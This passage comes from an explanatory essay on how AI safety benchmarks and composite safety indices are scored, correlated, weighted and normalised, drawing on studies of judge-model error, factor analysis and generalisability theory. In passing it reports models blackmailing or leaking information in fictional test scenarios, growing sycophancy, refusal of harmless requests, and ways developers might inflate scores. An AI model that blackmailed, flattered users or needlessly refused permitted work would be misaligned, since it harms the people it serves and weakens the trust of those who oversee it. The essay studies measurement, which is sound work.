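true rate = (measured rate − F) / (H − F)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose correcting scores for judge error with a sample of human-labelled answers. Their confidence intervals also allow for the uncertainty in that sample. In the example, the formula brings both systems back to 50%, but only if the auditor estimates H and F separately for each system. If she pools the labels and uses the average H (0.83) and F (0.23), the corrected rates are 62% and 38%, and the false gap grows from 14 points to about 23. A correction based on one model's answers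 could therefore make a comparison with another model worse.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a more general tool. It fits a single statistical model that estimates how the tested models differ, how harsh each judge is, and whether particular judges treat particular models differently. This differential treatment can reorder a ranking, for example when a judge favours its own answers, whereas overall harshness moves every model's score in the same direction. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, and auditors would still need human scores as a reference.

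### How often judges are wrong

Some checks find judges very accurate. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two judge models with human labels on 185 answers to harmful prompts. The judges agreed with the human labels in 182 and 183 cases on whether the model had refused, and in 178 and 177 cases on whether it had complied unsafely.

Even a judge that usually agrees with people can distort a failure rate when failures are rare. The first judge in the paper agreed with people 96% of the time, but the agreement statistics imply that it overstated the unsafe rate by a third, counting 20 unsafe answers (six of them false alarms) when people found 15.

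Judges do worse on unfamiliar or adversarial material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models, mostly to jailbreak prompts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the many plain refusals that are easy to judge. The result probably doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot answers, but it is a serious problem for any index with a jailbreak component.

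Style can also mislead judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic wording alone could skew a judge's preference between two sources of text by up to 98%. In Eiras, Zemour and colleagues' *Know Thy Judge* (2025), the share of harmful answers that judges missed rose by up to 24 percentage points after changes such as a different answer style. A developer could improve a model's score by making the model sound more apologetic.

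Automated safety scores still need human checks, even for recent models. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 97 harmful prompts and 1,836 altered versions of them. Both models refused more than 95% of the originals. Automated scorers flagged 312 cases where a model seemed to refuse the original but comply with an altered version, and people confirmed only 19. The other 293 weren't all judge errors, because some alterations had removed the harmful intent and left nothing to refuse. An automated index would have reported about 16 times as many of these failures as people confirmed, without separating flawed prompts from judge errors.

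Auditors often use several judges to reduce such errors, which helps but doesn't settle which verdict is right. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a test of a safety patch for open models, all three judges agreed on only 22.4% of items. Scoring the same answers with one judge instead of the majority could change the patch's measured effect on safety from positive to negative on some small models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that even their best panels of judges remained sensitive to superficial wording.

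### Whether benchmarks agree about the same harm

Many indices report a score for each harm, such as fraud or privacy. For such a score to mean much, different tests of the same harm should roughly agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked this with the multitrait-multimethod test, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. It measures several traits, each with several methods, to see whether the results depend more on the trait or the method.

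Here the traits are harms and the methods are benchmarks. The first correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models on fraud, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The second compares the fraud scores with scores for other harms, such as malware, within one benchmark. If fraud is a distinct property that the benchmarks measure well, the first correlation should be higher. If the second is higher, a model's score depends more on the benchmark than on the harm named in the label.

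| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
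| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Privacy clearly fails. Fraud passes, but only by 0.029, and the pass is weak because with 13 models a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The abliterated models probably also inflate both columns, because a model that never refuses will rank near the bottom for almost any harm. Some of the agreement about fraud may therefore be agreement about which models have lost their refusals.

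Privacy's gap is more than ten times as large, plausibly because scorers set different thresholds for harm. The prompts they disagreed about most include questions such as how data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers count an explanation as harmful, while others count only step-by-step instructions. Benchmarks may also use "privacy" for different kinds of requests. The researchers matched categories by label, so they call the analysis exploratory. In either case, an auditor can't substitute one benchmark's privacy score for another's.

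Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) varied only the judge and found a similar divide between overt and subtler harms. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, they had six judges assess answers from GPT-4o-mini and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When the judges rated whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for violence, crime and similar topics, but −0.04 for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance.

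In that second group, pairs of judges still gave the same verdict 74% of the time. Most judges called nearly everything safe, so they would often have agreed by chance. But Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. That is a disagreement about policy, and a majority vote would hide it without resolving it.

The problem extends beyond small open models and five benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. They note that a weak correlation can mean that a test is bad, or that two good tests define the concept differently. Benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more with each other than benchmarks for the same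 concept did.

Their clearest example is the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, which ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial model releases, so a company could improve the "bias" component of its score by making the model better at reasoning.

### What the prompts leave out

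A question's format can change a model's safety score even when its content stays the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice and open questions, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One model scored 90% on a bias test with answer options and 99% without them. The two formats need different scorers, so the gap between formats combines the effects of prompt and scorer. Gringras also found that using keywords instead of a judge model to detect refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

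Some test prompts labeled harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large jailbreak study and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about politics. A model that gives useful answers to the other nine still gets a worse safety score.

Some test prompts are too easy to refuse. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that two widely used prompt collections contain many near-duplicates and rely on openly sinister wording that real wrongdoers would rarely use, so a good score on them can overstate a model's safety.

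A refusal rate on harmful prompts can't show whether a model understood the requests or reacted to sensitive words. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested this with 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones that kept the same sensitive vocabulary. A 7-billion-parameter model with standard safety training refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones. After training designed to make it attend to intent, it refused 98.00% of the harmful prompts and 32.67% of the harmless ones. On the harmful prompts alone, the second version looks worse by one prompt in 150. An index can detect the improvement only if it includes matched harmless prompts.

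Adding benchmarks to an index won't necessarily widen its coverage. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers partly understand, and just two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

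Another way to check a benchmark's coverage is to compare its prompts with developers' own safety claims. Moshood and colleagues collected 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test 29 of them by prompting the model. Most of the rest concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. The prompts the researchers used from the SORRY-Bench benchmark came from the same broad subject areas but tested only 17 of those 29 claims.

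## Whether the parts of a safety index measure one thing

Even with sound prompts and an accurate scorer for every component, an auditor has to decide whether the components belong in one average. Averaging helps if they all measure the same property, because the errors of the separate tests partly cancel out. But if they measure different properties, two models with the same average may behave very differently. Psychologists working on intelligence testing developed methods for telling these cases apart, and researchers now apply those methods to safety benchmarks.

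### How item response theory works

A pass rate counts every item equally, even one that nearly all models pass. Item response theory estimates how able each model is and how informative each item is at the same time. Its two-parameter version uses this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model passes an item, meaning that it gives the response the benchmark rewards, such as a refusal. θ is the model's ability, which here means its tendency to give such responses. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. For an item with b = 0 and a = 1, a model with θ = 1 passes 73% of the time and a model with θ = −1 passes 27% of the time. If a is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so an auditor learns much more about a model's ability from one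 answer.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit the recorded answers. This can go wrong when there are few models. For example, if an item happens to split the models perfectly, the best-fitting value of its discrimination, a, is infinite. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem by fitting the formula separately to two halves of their models. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that make extreme values unlikely raised this to 68%.

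The method is most useful near the top of the scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to six safety benchmarks. The estimated abilities ranked models almost exactly as the pass rates did, but spread out the best ones. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, while their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the formula's scale, but the differences can still be real. A rise in pass rate from 0.957 to 0.999 reduces failures from 43 per 1,000 items to 1.

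The formula gives a model one ability per benchmark, on the assumption that all the items in a benchmark measure the same ability. Spagliardi and colleagues did not extend that assumption across benchmarks, because safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how far the assumption extends. They collected answers from 192 chat models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis to the eight ability estimates for the 134 models that had a valid score on every retained item.

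Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between tests. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, one unobserved skill may explain both marks. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them, and a negative loading means that the test score falls as the factor rises.

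One factor explained 47% of the variance between models but fitted the data badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual correlations, was 0.32, and the usual target is below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three and named them after the benchmarks that load on them.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer |
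|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | BLEURT-20, a text-similarity model |
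| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests | String matching |

The evidence against a single factor is much stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One common criterion for choosing the number of factors favoured two, and no solution fitted closely by RMSEA. The researchers also fitted a model with several abilities directly to the individual answers. Adding a second ability greatly improved its predictions for held-out models, a third added about half as much improvement as the second, and a fourth added only slightly more. They conclude that there are at least two factors and use three to describe the rest.

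The sample is less varied than its size suggests. Of the 192 models, 88 come from Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google, and models from the same developer probably behave similarly in many ways. The sample also includes few of the strongest models of 2026.

### Whether a factor comes from the scorer

The factor labels don't fit all the benchmarks. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so its content fits with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it shares a factor with a health benchmark instead. These two are the only benchmarks in the set that use string matching, which looks for fixed phrases in an answer. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal, yet it shares a factor with TruthfulQA.

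The benchmarks group by type of scorer. Language models judge all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, string matching scores both benchmarks on the contextual harm factor, and the remaining two use smaller models trained for scoring. This could be a coincidence, since there are only eight benchmarks and one could classify the scorers differently. But one would expect this pattern if the factors partly reflected the scoring method. Gringras's finding that keywords and a judge model lead to different conclusions about refusals makes this explanation more plausible.

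Whether the scorer explains the contextual harm factor depends on how Health-ORSC scores refusals. If a stock phrase such as "I cannot help" earns a point on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, models that use it often would do well on both, whatever else they wrote. If the phrase earns a point on AdvBench but loses one on Health-ORSC, the scorer would push the two scores apart, and their positive correlation of 0.58 would need another explanation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give the scoring direction for harmful requests, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA, but not for Health-ORSC by name. The full title of Health-ORSC describes it as a test of both over-refusal and safe answers, which makes the direction hard to guess.

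They do not discuss the shared scorer, but they warn that their factor names summarise patterns and are "not necessarily validated constructs", and that they cannot cleanly decide between two and three dimensions. Marking the existing AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge could test the scorer explanation without collecting new answers. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal factor, the contextual harm factor would have come largely from string matching. Khan and Hadfield-Menell crossed prompts and scorers in this way, but on five other benchmarks.

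### How an average can cancel itself

The refusal factor is easier to interpret, and it creates the biggest problem for a simple average. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse more of the harmless requests that look harmful.

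Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. A lenient model refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 75% of the harmless ones. Both average 67.5, so an auditor who saw only the average could not tell that the strict model refuses most of the harmless requests while the lenient one helps with 40% of the harmful ones.

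The same cancellation makes the average noisier. If two components each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = (1 + ρ) / 2

The average keeps 94.5% of the variance when the correlation ρ between the two components is 0.89, but only 14% when ρ is −0.72. Suppose each component has a reliability of 0.9, so that 0.1 of its variance is noise. If the noise in the two components is independent, the average has a noise variance of 0.05. That is about a twentieth of the average's variance in the first case and more than a third in the second, so averaging two reliable components can produce an index with a reliability of only about 0.64.

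Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar effect in their data. They averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and tried to reproduce the ranking from 25 well-chosen items. The two rankings correlated at 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that needless refusals raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing that one test helped more than any of their methods for choosing better items. They note that estimating an incoherent composite more efficiently does not make it coherent.

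But the reversed index measures strictness, so it rewards a chatbot for refusing harmless questions, which few buyers want. An index can also be useful without measuring a single thing. A consumer price index combines rent and bread even if their prices move in opposite directions, because households pay for both. An auditor could combine harmful answers and needless refusals because both do harm. She would have to justify the weights by how much harm each does, since the correlations don't determine them, and she should still report the two parts separately.

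The trade-off also depends on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and paired harmless ones. The rates of harmful compliance and needless refusal were almost unrelated (correlation −0.099), and needless refusals were fairly rare, at 11.9% on average. OR-Bench-Hard uses harmless prompts that models find especially difficult, so it probably shows a trade-off that seldom arises with ordinary requests.

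### The evidence for a general factor

The best evidence that alignment is one thing comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to accepting shutdown. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns, for example from a user who claims expertise to defend a bad business plan. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 37 scores that varies most between models, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Only self-preservation had a negative loading on the first component, and it was small (−0.113).

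This contradicts the three-factor result less than it seems to. None of the benchmark's six categories measures needless refusal, the component most likely to oppose the others. One judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, also scored all the behaviours. If a model's general manner affected its ratings, all 37 scores could rise together. Petrova and Burden compared the judge's ratings with people's on 50 scenarios. Overall scores correlated well (0.84), but agreement about which faults an answer showed was poor (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). An overall impression could therefore have influenced the ratings.

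They also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as evidence that the behaviours measure a common construct. Alpha is a standard measure of internal consistency, and for k standardised scores with an average correlation of r, it is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54 between them, alpha is 0.978. Because alpha is calculated from only those two numbers, it provides no evidence beyond the average correlation. Even if that correlation were only 0.2, alpha would be 0.90, because there are so many behaviours. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are too few for 37 behaviours and that the structure may not be stable. They add that the behaviours may rise together simply because developers train for all of them at once.

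Tests within one benchmark can also appear to measure one thing. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found a single dominant factor in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, and concluded that models refuse different harms largely through a shared mechanism. This finding fits the high correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. It supports an index of refusal, but such an index could not replace measures of truthfulness or unnecessary refusal.

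*DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models and reached the opposite conclusion, that safety is specific to each dimension. It cites as confirmation that no model came first on more than two of its tests for severe risks. That evidence is weak where scores are close together. On two of the tests, the average safety rate was at least 95%, so small differences could decide which model came first.

### Whether a ranking would survive other tests

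Factor analysis describes how tests relate to one another. An auditor also wants to know whether a model's position would stay the same if she had chosen different tests, a question that generalisability theory addresses. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory, describes it as the study of how far a score from one set of conditions generalises to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable.

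Gringras applied the theory to scaffolds, the software around a model that may let it use tools or split a task into steps. The study ran models directly and through three scaffolds on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal. For this design, the generalisability coefficient is

G = V_m / (V_m + V_ms/n_s + V_mb/n_b + V_msb/(n_s × n_b))

V_m is the variance between models that would remain across all acceptable scaffolds and benchmarks. V_ms is the variance that arises because some models do relatively better with certain scaffolds, and V_mb is the same for benchmarks. V_msb covers combinations of the two, plus leftover noise. n_s and n_b are the numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks, both 4 here. G is 1 if the ranking would be the same under any acceptable choice of tests and 0 if the average gives no information about the ranking.

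One model lacked valid sycophancy data, so Gringras estimated G from the other five. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. V_m was about 0.00069, so the models' underlying averages had a standard deviation of only about 2.6 percentage points. Together, G and V_m imply that the error in each model's average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Most of this error comes from V_mb, because models that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another.

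More benchmarks would help, but slowly. For eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected G is 0.51. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives 0.80 as the usual standard for decisions about individuals. If the error keeps shrinking in proportion to the number of benchmarks, reaching 0.80 would take nearly fifty. Near-copies of one benchmark wouldn't count, and few audits could run that many distinct safety benchmarks.

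The wide interval means that these projections could be far off. Gringras calculated the interval by drawing five models at random, with repeats, 10,000 times. Five models allow only 126 different samples, and many contain just two or three distinct models. The estimate also changes with the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy test, 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, and 0 on the data before exclusions.

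Such an interval includes values that most testers would accept, so it can't show that composite indices are unreliable. It also means that this study provides no good evidence that its own index is reliable, and anyone who wants to approve a model based on that index still has to supply the evidence. Gringras concludes roughly the same, writing that a single score is not "a defensible basis for a deployment go/no-go decision" today. That is reasonable for the four-benchmark average, but five models are too few to support the claim for all composite indices.

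A low G can also occur when a measure is sound but the models score alike. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one safety measure had a G of 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, even though the raters did not disagree unusually often. Five models that are about equally safe are hard to rank even with an excellent test, but an auditor who only wants to know whether all five exceed some minimum may not need a ranking.

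That kind of decision, though, requires the dependability coefficient instead of G. The tutorial recommends it whenever the absolute score matters, as it does with a pass mark. It also counts as error anything that raises or lowers all models' scores together, such as an easier benchmark, so it can't be higher than G. In Gringras's data, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model only 1.5%. A pass mark of 80% would therefore set quite a different standard with another set of benchmarks.

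The coefficient would be much higher if the auditor cared only about these four benchmarks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that when testers treat a condition as fixed, differences that depend on it count as part of the true score instead of as error. A company could honestly report a reliable average on four named tests, but it could not use that figure to claim that its ranking on "safety" is reliable.

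Gringras also objects to composites on principle and proposes a scorecard without one. The scorecard lists the safety rate for every combination of benchmark and scaffold, because averages hide how much the combinations differ. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts and often drops the answer options. It lowered scores on the truthfulness test by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the loss was 7.3 points, or one additional failure for every 14 items. A buyer who plans to use map-reduce therefore needs the figure for her own model rather than a general average.

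The scorecard shows when a model has become less truthful but makes fewer needless refusals. It leaves readers to weigh one change against the other, and they may know no better than the index maker how to do that.

### Safety scores and general capability

Components can also rise together because more capable models do better on all of them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) popularized this concern in *Safetywashing*. For each model, they combined scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, the first principal component, which captured about 71% of the variance among chat models. They then correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks.

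About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, while pairs of capability tests correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. A developer could raise such safety scores by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

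On other benchmarks, the correlation with capability was negative. More capable models were more sycophantic (−0.67 between capability and resistance to sycophancy) and did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that tests for power-seeking and harmful conduct (−0.50). A test's format could matter as much as its topic. On BBQ, the bias test that Desai and colleagues found to rank models like a reasoning test, the correlation with capability was 0.77 for questions whose text contains the answer and −0.37 for questions where the correct response is that the answer can't be determined.

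These results come from models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, which are long out of date. Later studies still find a link, but it is less uniform. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models. Capability could therefore account for about 52% of the variation in what they call general alignment.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. Even on a single benchmark, the link between safety scores and capability depended on how they calculated the score. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The share of safe records labelled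 correctly correlated with MMLU at only 0.16.

That second figure had been 0.85 on the first nine models. Another early result also disappeared when more models were added. On seven models, R-Judge seemed to conflict with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. On 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so seven models are far too few to establish what safety tests have in common.

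The correlation between capability and safety also varied with the behaviour. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the sample grew. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, so these data don't show whether newer models follow a different pattern.

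*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared the automated audit scores of safe models with those of models stripped of their refusals, and the scores of large models with those of small ones. Some dimensions, such as cooperation with misuse, separated safe from unsafe models and depended little on size. A dimension for bizarre behaviour depended more on size and did little to separate safe from unsafe models. An index that averaged all the dimensions would therefore partly measure model size.

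A correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety score measures nothing else, because the developers who can afford the most capable models can also afford the most safety training. Comparing models from the same developer partly controls for this. Wang, Han and colleagues found that the correlations within developers varied in sign and averaged near zero (−0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks). Models from different developers also differed in safety when their scores on knowledge tests were similar. An auditor can report capability beside the index and compare models of similar capability. If two such models differ widely on the index, capability is unlikely to be the reason.

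## How weights and averaging decide the ranking

Even when an auditor has sound scores for every component, the formula she uses to combine them into one number can determine which model ranks first. Suppose she has tested three models, and each score is the share of items on which the model did the right thing.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
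| A | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

A is strict, B is decent at everything, and C handles requests well but often misleads its users. If one model did at least as well as another on all three components, no choice of weights could rank it lower. But each model here beats each of the others on at least one component, so the choice of formula can change the ranking.

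### Three formulas and three orders

The usual choices are the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. The arithmetic mean is the weighted sum introduced earlier, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃. The other two are

geometric mean = z₁^w₁ × z₂^w₂ × z₃^w₃

minimum = the lowest of z₁, z₂ and z₃

| Formula | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.767 | B, C, A |
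| Arithmetic mean, weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.840 | A, C, B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.732 | 0.800 | 0.727 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | B, A, C |

A small change in one weight can reverse the whole ranking. If the auditor raises the weight on refusing harmful requests and splits the rest equally, all three models score exactly 0.80 when that weight is 5/11, or about 0.455. The order is B, C, A at 0.45 and A, C, B at 0.46. The auditor has no good reason to prefer one of those weights to the other, so she shouldn't name a winner based on either. Even at 0.6, A and C differ by only 0.008, which is less than the standard error of about 0.010 that the gap would have if each score came from 500 independent items.

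An arithmetic mean lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another, which is called compensation. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to indices that rank countries. It explains that the weights in an arithmetic mean are rates of exchange between measures, although people usually choose them to reflect importance. If refusing harmful requests has a weight of 0.6 and honesty has a weight of 0.2, a one-point gain in refusal offsets a three-point loss in honesty. An auditor who thinks refusal is "three times as important" may not have meant to accept that trade.

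The geometric mean penalizes low scores more than the arithmetic mean does. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.14. Raising one of its 1s to a 2 would increase that mean by 19%, while an extra point on any indicator would increase the second country's by only 4%. A developer judged this way has good reason to work on its model's worst component. But the geometric mean still lets high scores offset low ones. It also puts A first and B last with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

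Using the minimum component score requires no weights and prevents a high score from offsetting a low one. But it discards every result except the worst, which may be the worst partly by chance. If B's true rate is 0.80 on all three components, with 500 items each, its measured minimum will average about 0.785. With twelve such components it would average about 0.77, so a broader test would make the same model look worse.

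Making a rare failure rarer barely changes the score under any of these formulas. If A cut its failures on harmful requests from 2% to 0.2%, both equally weighted means would rise by less than 0.01, and the minimum would stay at 0.50. If those failures include help with a serious attack, the auditor needs to report them separately.

### Nominal and effective weights

The weights in a formula are nominal weights. A component's effective weight is its share of the differences between models' final scores, and it can be very different. If every model scores 0.95 on honesty, honesty can't affect the order, even with a nominal weight of 0.9. For a weighted sum, one common measure is

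effective weight = w × Cov(z, index) / Var(index)

Var is the variance of the index across models, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the component and the index rise and fall together. The effective weights of all the components add up to 1.

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, give enough data to calculate the effective weights in their index. They tested whether eight models report expert opinion when asked for it and give their own view when asked for that. The index adds three components, then slightly raises the total for models whose views stay consistent. The effective weights below are calculated from the published scores, before that adjustment.

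| Component | Nominal weight | Effective weight | Rank correlation with final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in first-person wording, such as "I think" | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.857 |
| Change in the share of sentences that take a stance | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.905 |
| Change in overall content between two prompts | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.357 |

The third component has a larger nominal weight than the first but only about a fifth as much effective weight. The models' scores on it lie close together, between 0.795 and 1, and correlate only weakly with their scores on the other two components.

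The first two components also overlap. Their rank correlation across the eight models is 0.95, so a model that ranks high on one usually ranks high on the other. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, because two indicators that measure the same thing act as one indicator with their combined weight, which here is 0.70. CHI and XBI in the Alignment Quality Index are the extreme case of this overlap. When a gain on one component tends to come with a loss on another, as with refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the two partly cancel out.

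Two components can correlate and still measure different things, so correlation alone is not a reason to cut their weights. The handbook gives the example of an index of online business, where the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet one might want to count both. Similarly, resisting fraud and resisting malware may go together in today's models, but a bank could care about each of them. The auditor can use correlations to find components that may overlap, but she has to decide whether to cut their weights from what the components mean.

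The number of items in each part of an index can also determine how much that part counts. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, examined the results of 1,000 open models on MMLU, the exam benchmark. About 78% of its 14,042 questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), so the pooled score mostly reflects performance in non-STEM subjects. Choosing the top 50 models by pooled score leaves out about 22% of the models that a buyer interested in STEM would have chosen, even though ability in the two parts has an estimated correlation of 0.965. AILuminate's overall grade also pools its answers, so parts with more items count for more there too.

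### How another model can change the order

An index maker can normalise components in several ways. The z-score subtracts the average of the models tested from each model's score and divides the result by their standard deviation. Min-max normalisation gives the worst model 0, the best 1, and the others proportional scores in between. Both methods make each model's normalised score depend on the other models in the test.

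Under equal weights, min-max normalisation alone reverses the order of A, B and C, giving averages of 0.667 for A, 0.611 for C and 0.583 for B. Scores for refusing harmful requests have a range of only 0.18, compared with 0.40 and 0.35 for the other two components. Rescaling all three to the same range is equivalent to weighting the original scores by 0.51 for refusing harmful requests and by 0.23 and 0.26 for the other two. After normalisation, the geometric mean and the minimum cannot rank the models, because each model scores lowest on some component and so gets 0 on both.

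Now suppose the auditor adds model D, which someone has altered to stop it refusing. It scores 0.20 for refusing harmful requests, 0.90 for answering harmless ones and 0.60 for honesty. D comes last, but it widens the range of scores on harmful requests from 0.18 to 0.78, so B's shortfall there counts for less. B rises from last place to first with 0.840, while A stays at 0.667 and C gets 0.654.

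Averaging ranks avoids the problem of units, but not this one. The OECD handbook describes the Borda rule, which gives a country no points for coming last on an indicator, one for coming next to last, and so on. Applied to models, it is equivalent to an average win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. The handbook's example has seven indicators, which could as well be seven safety tests of models P, Q, R and S:

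| Number of tests | Order on those tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | R, Q, P, S |
| 2 | Q, P, S, R |
| 2 | P, S, R, Q |

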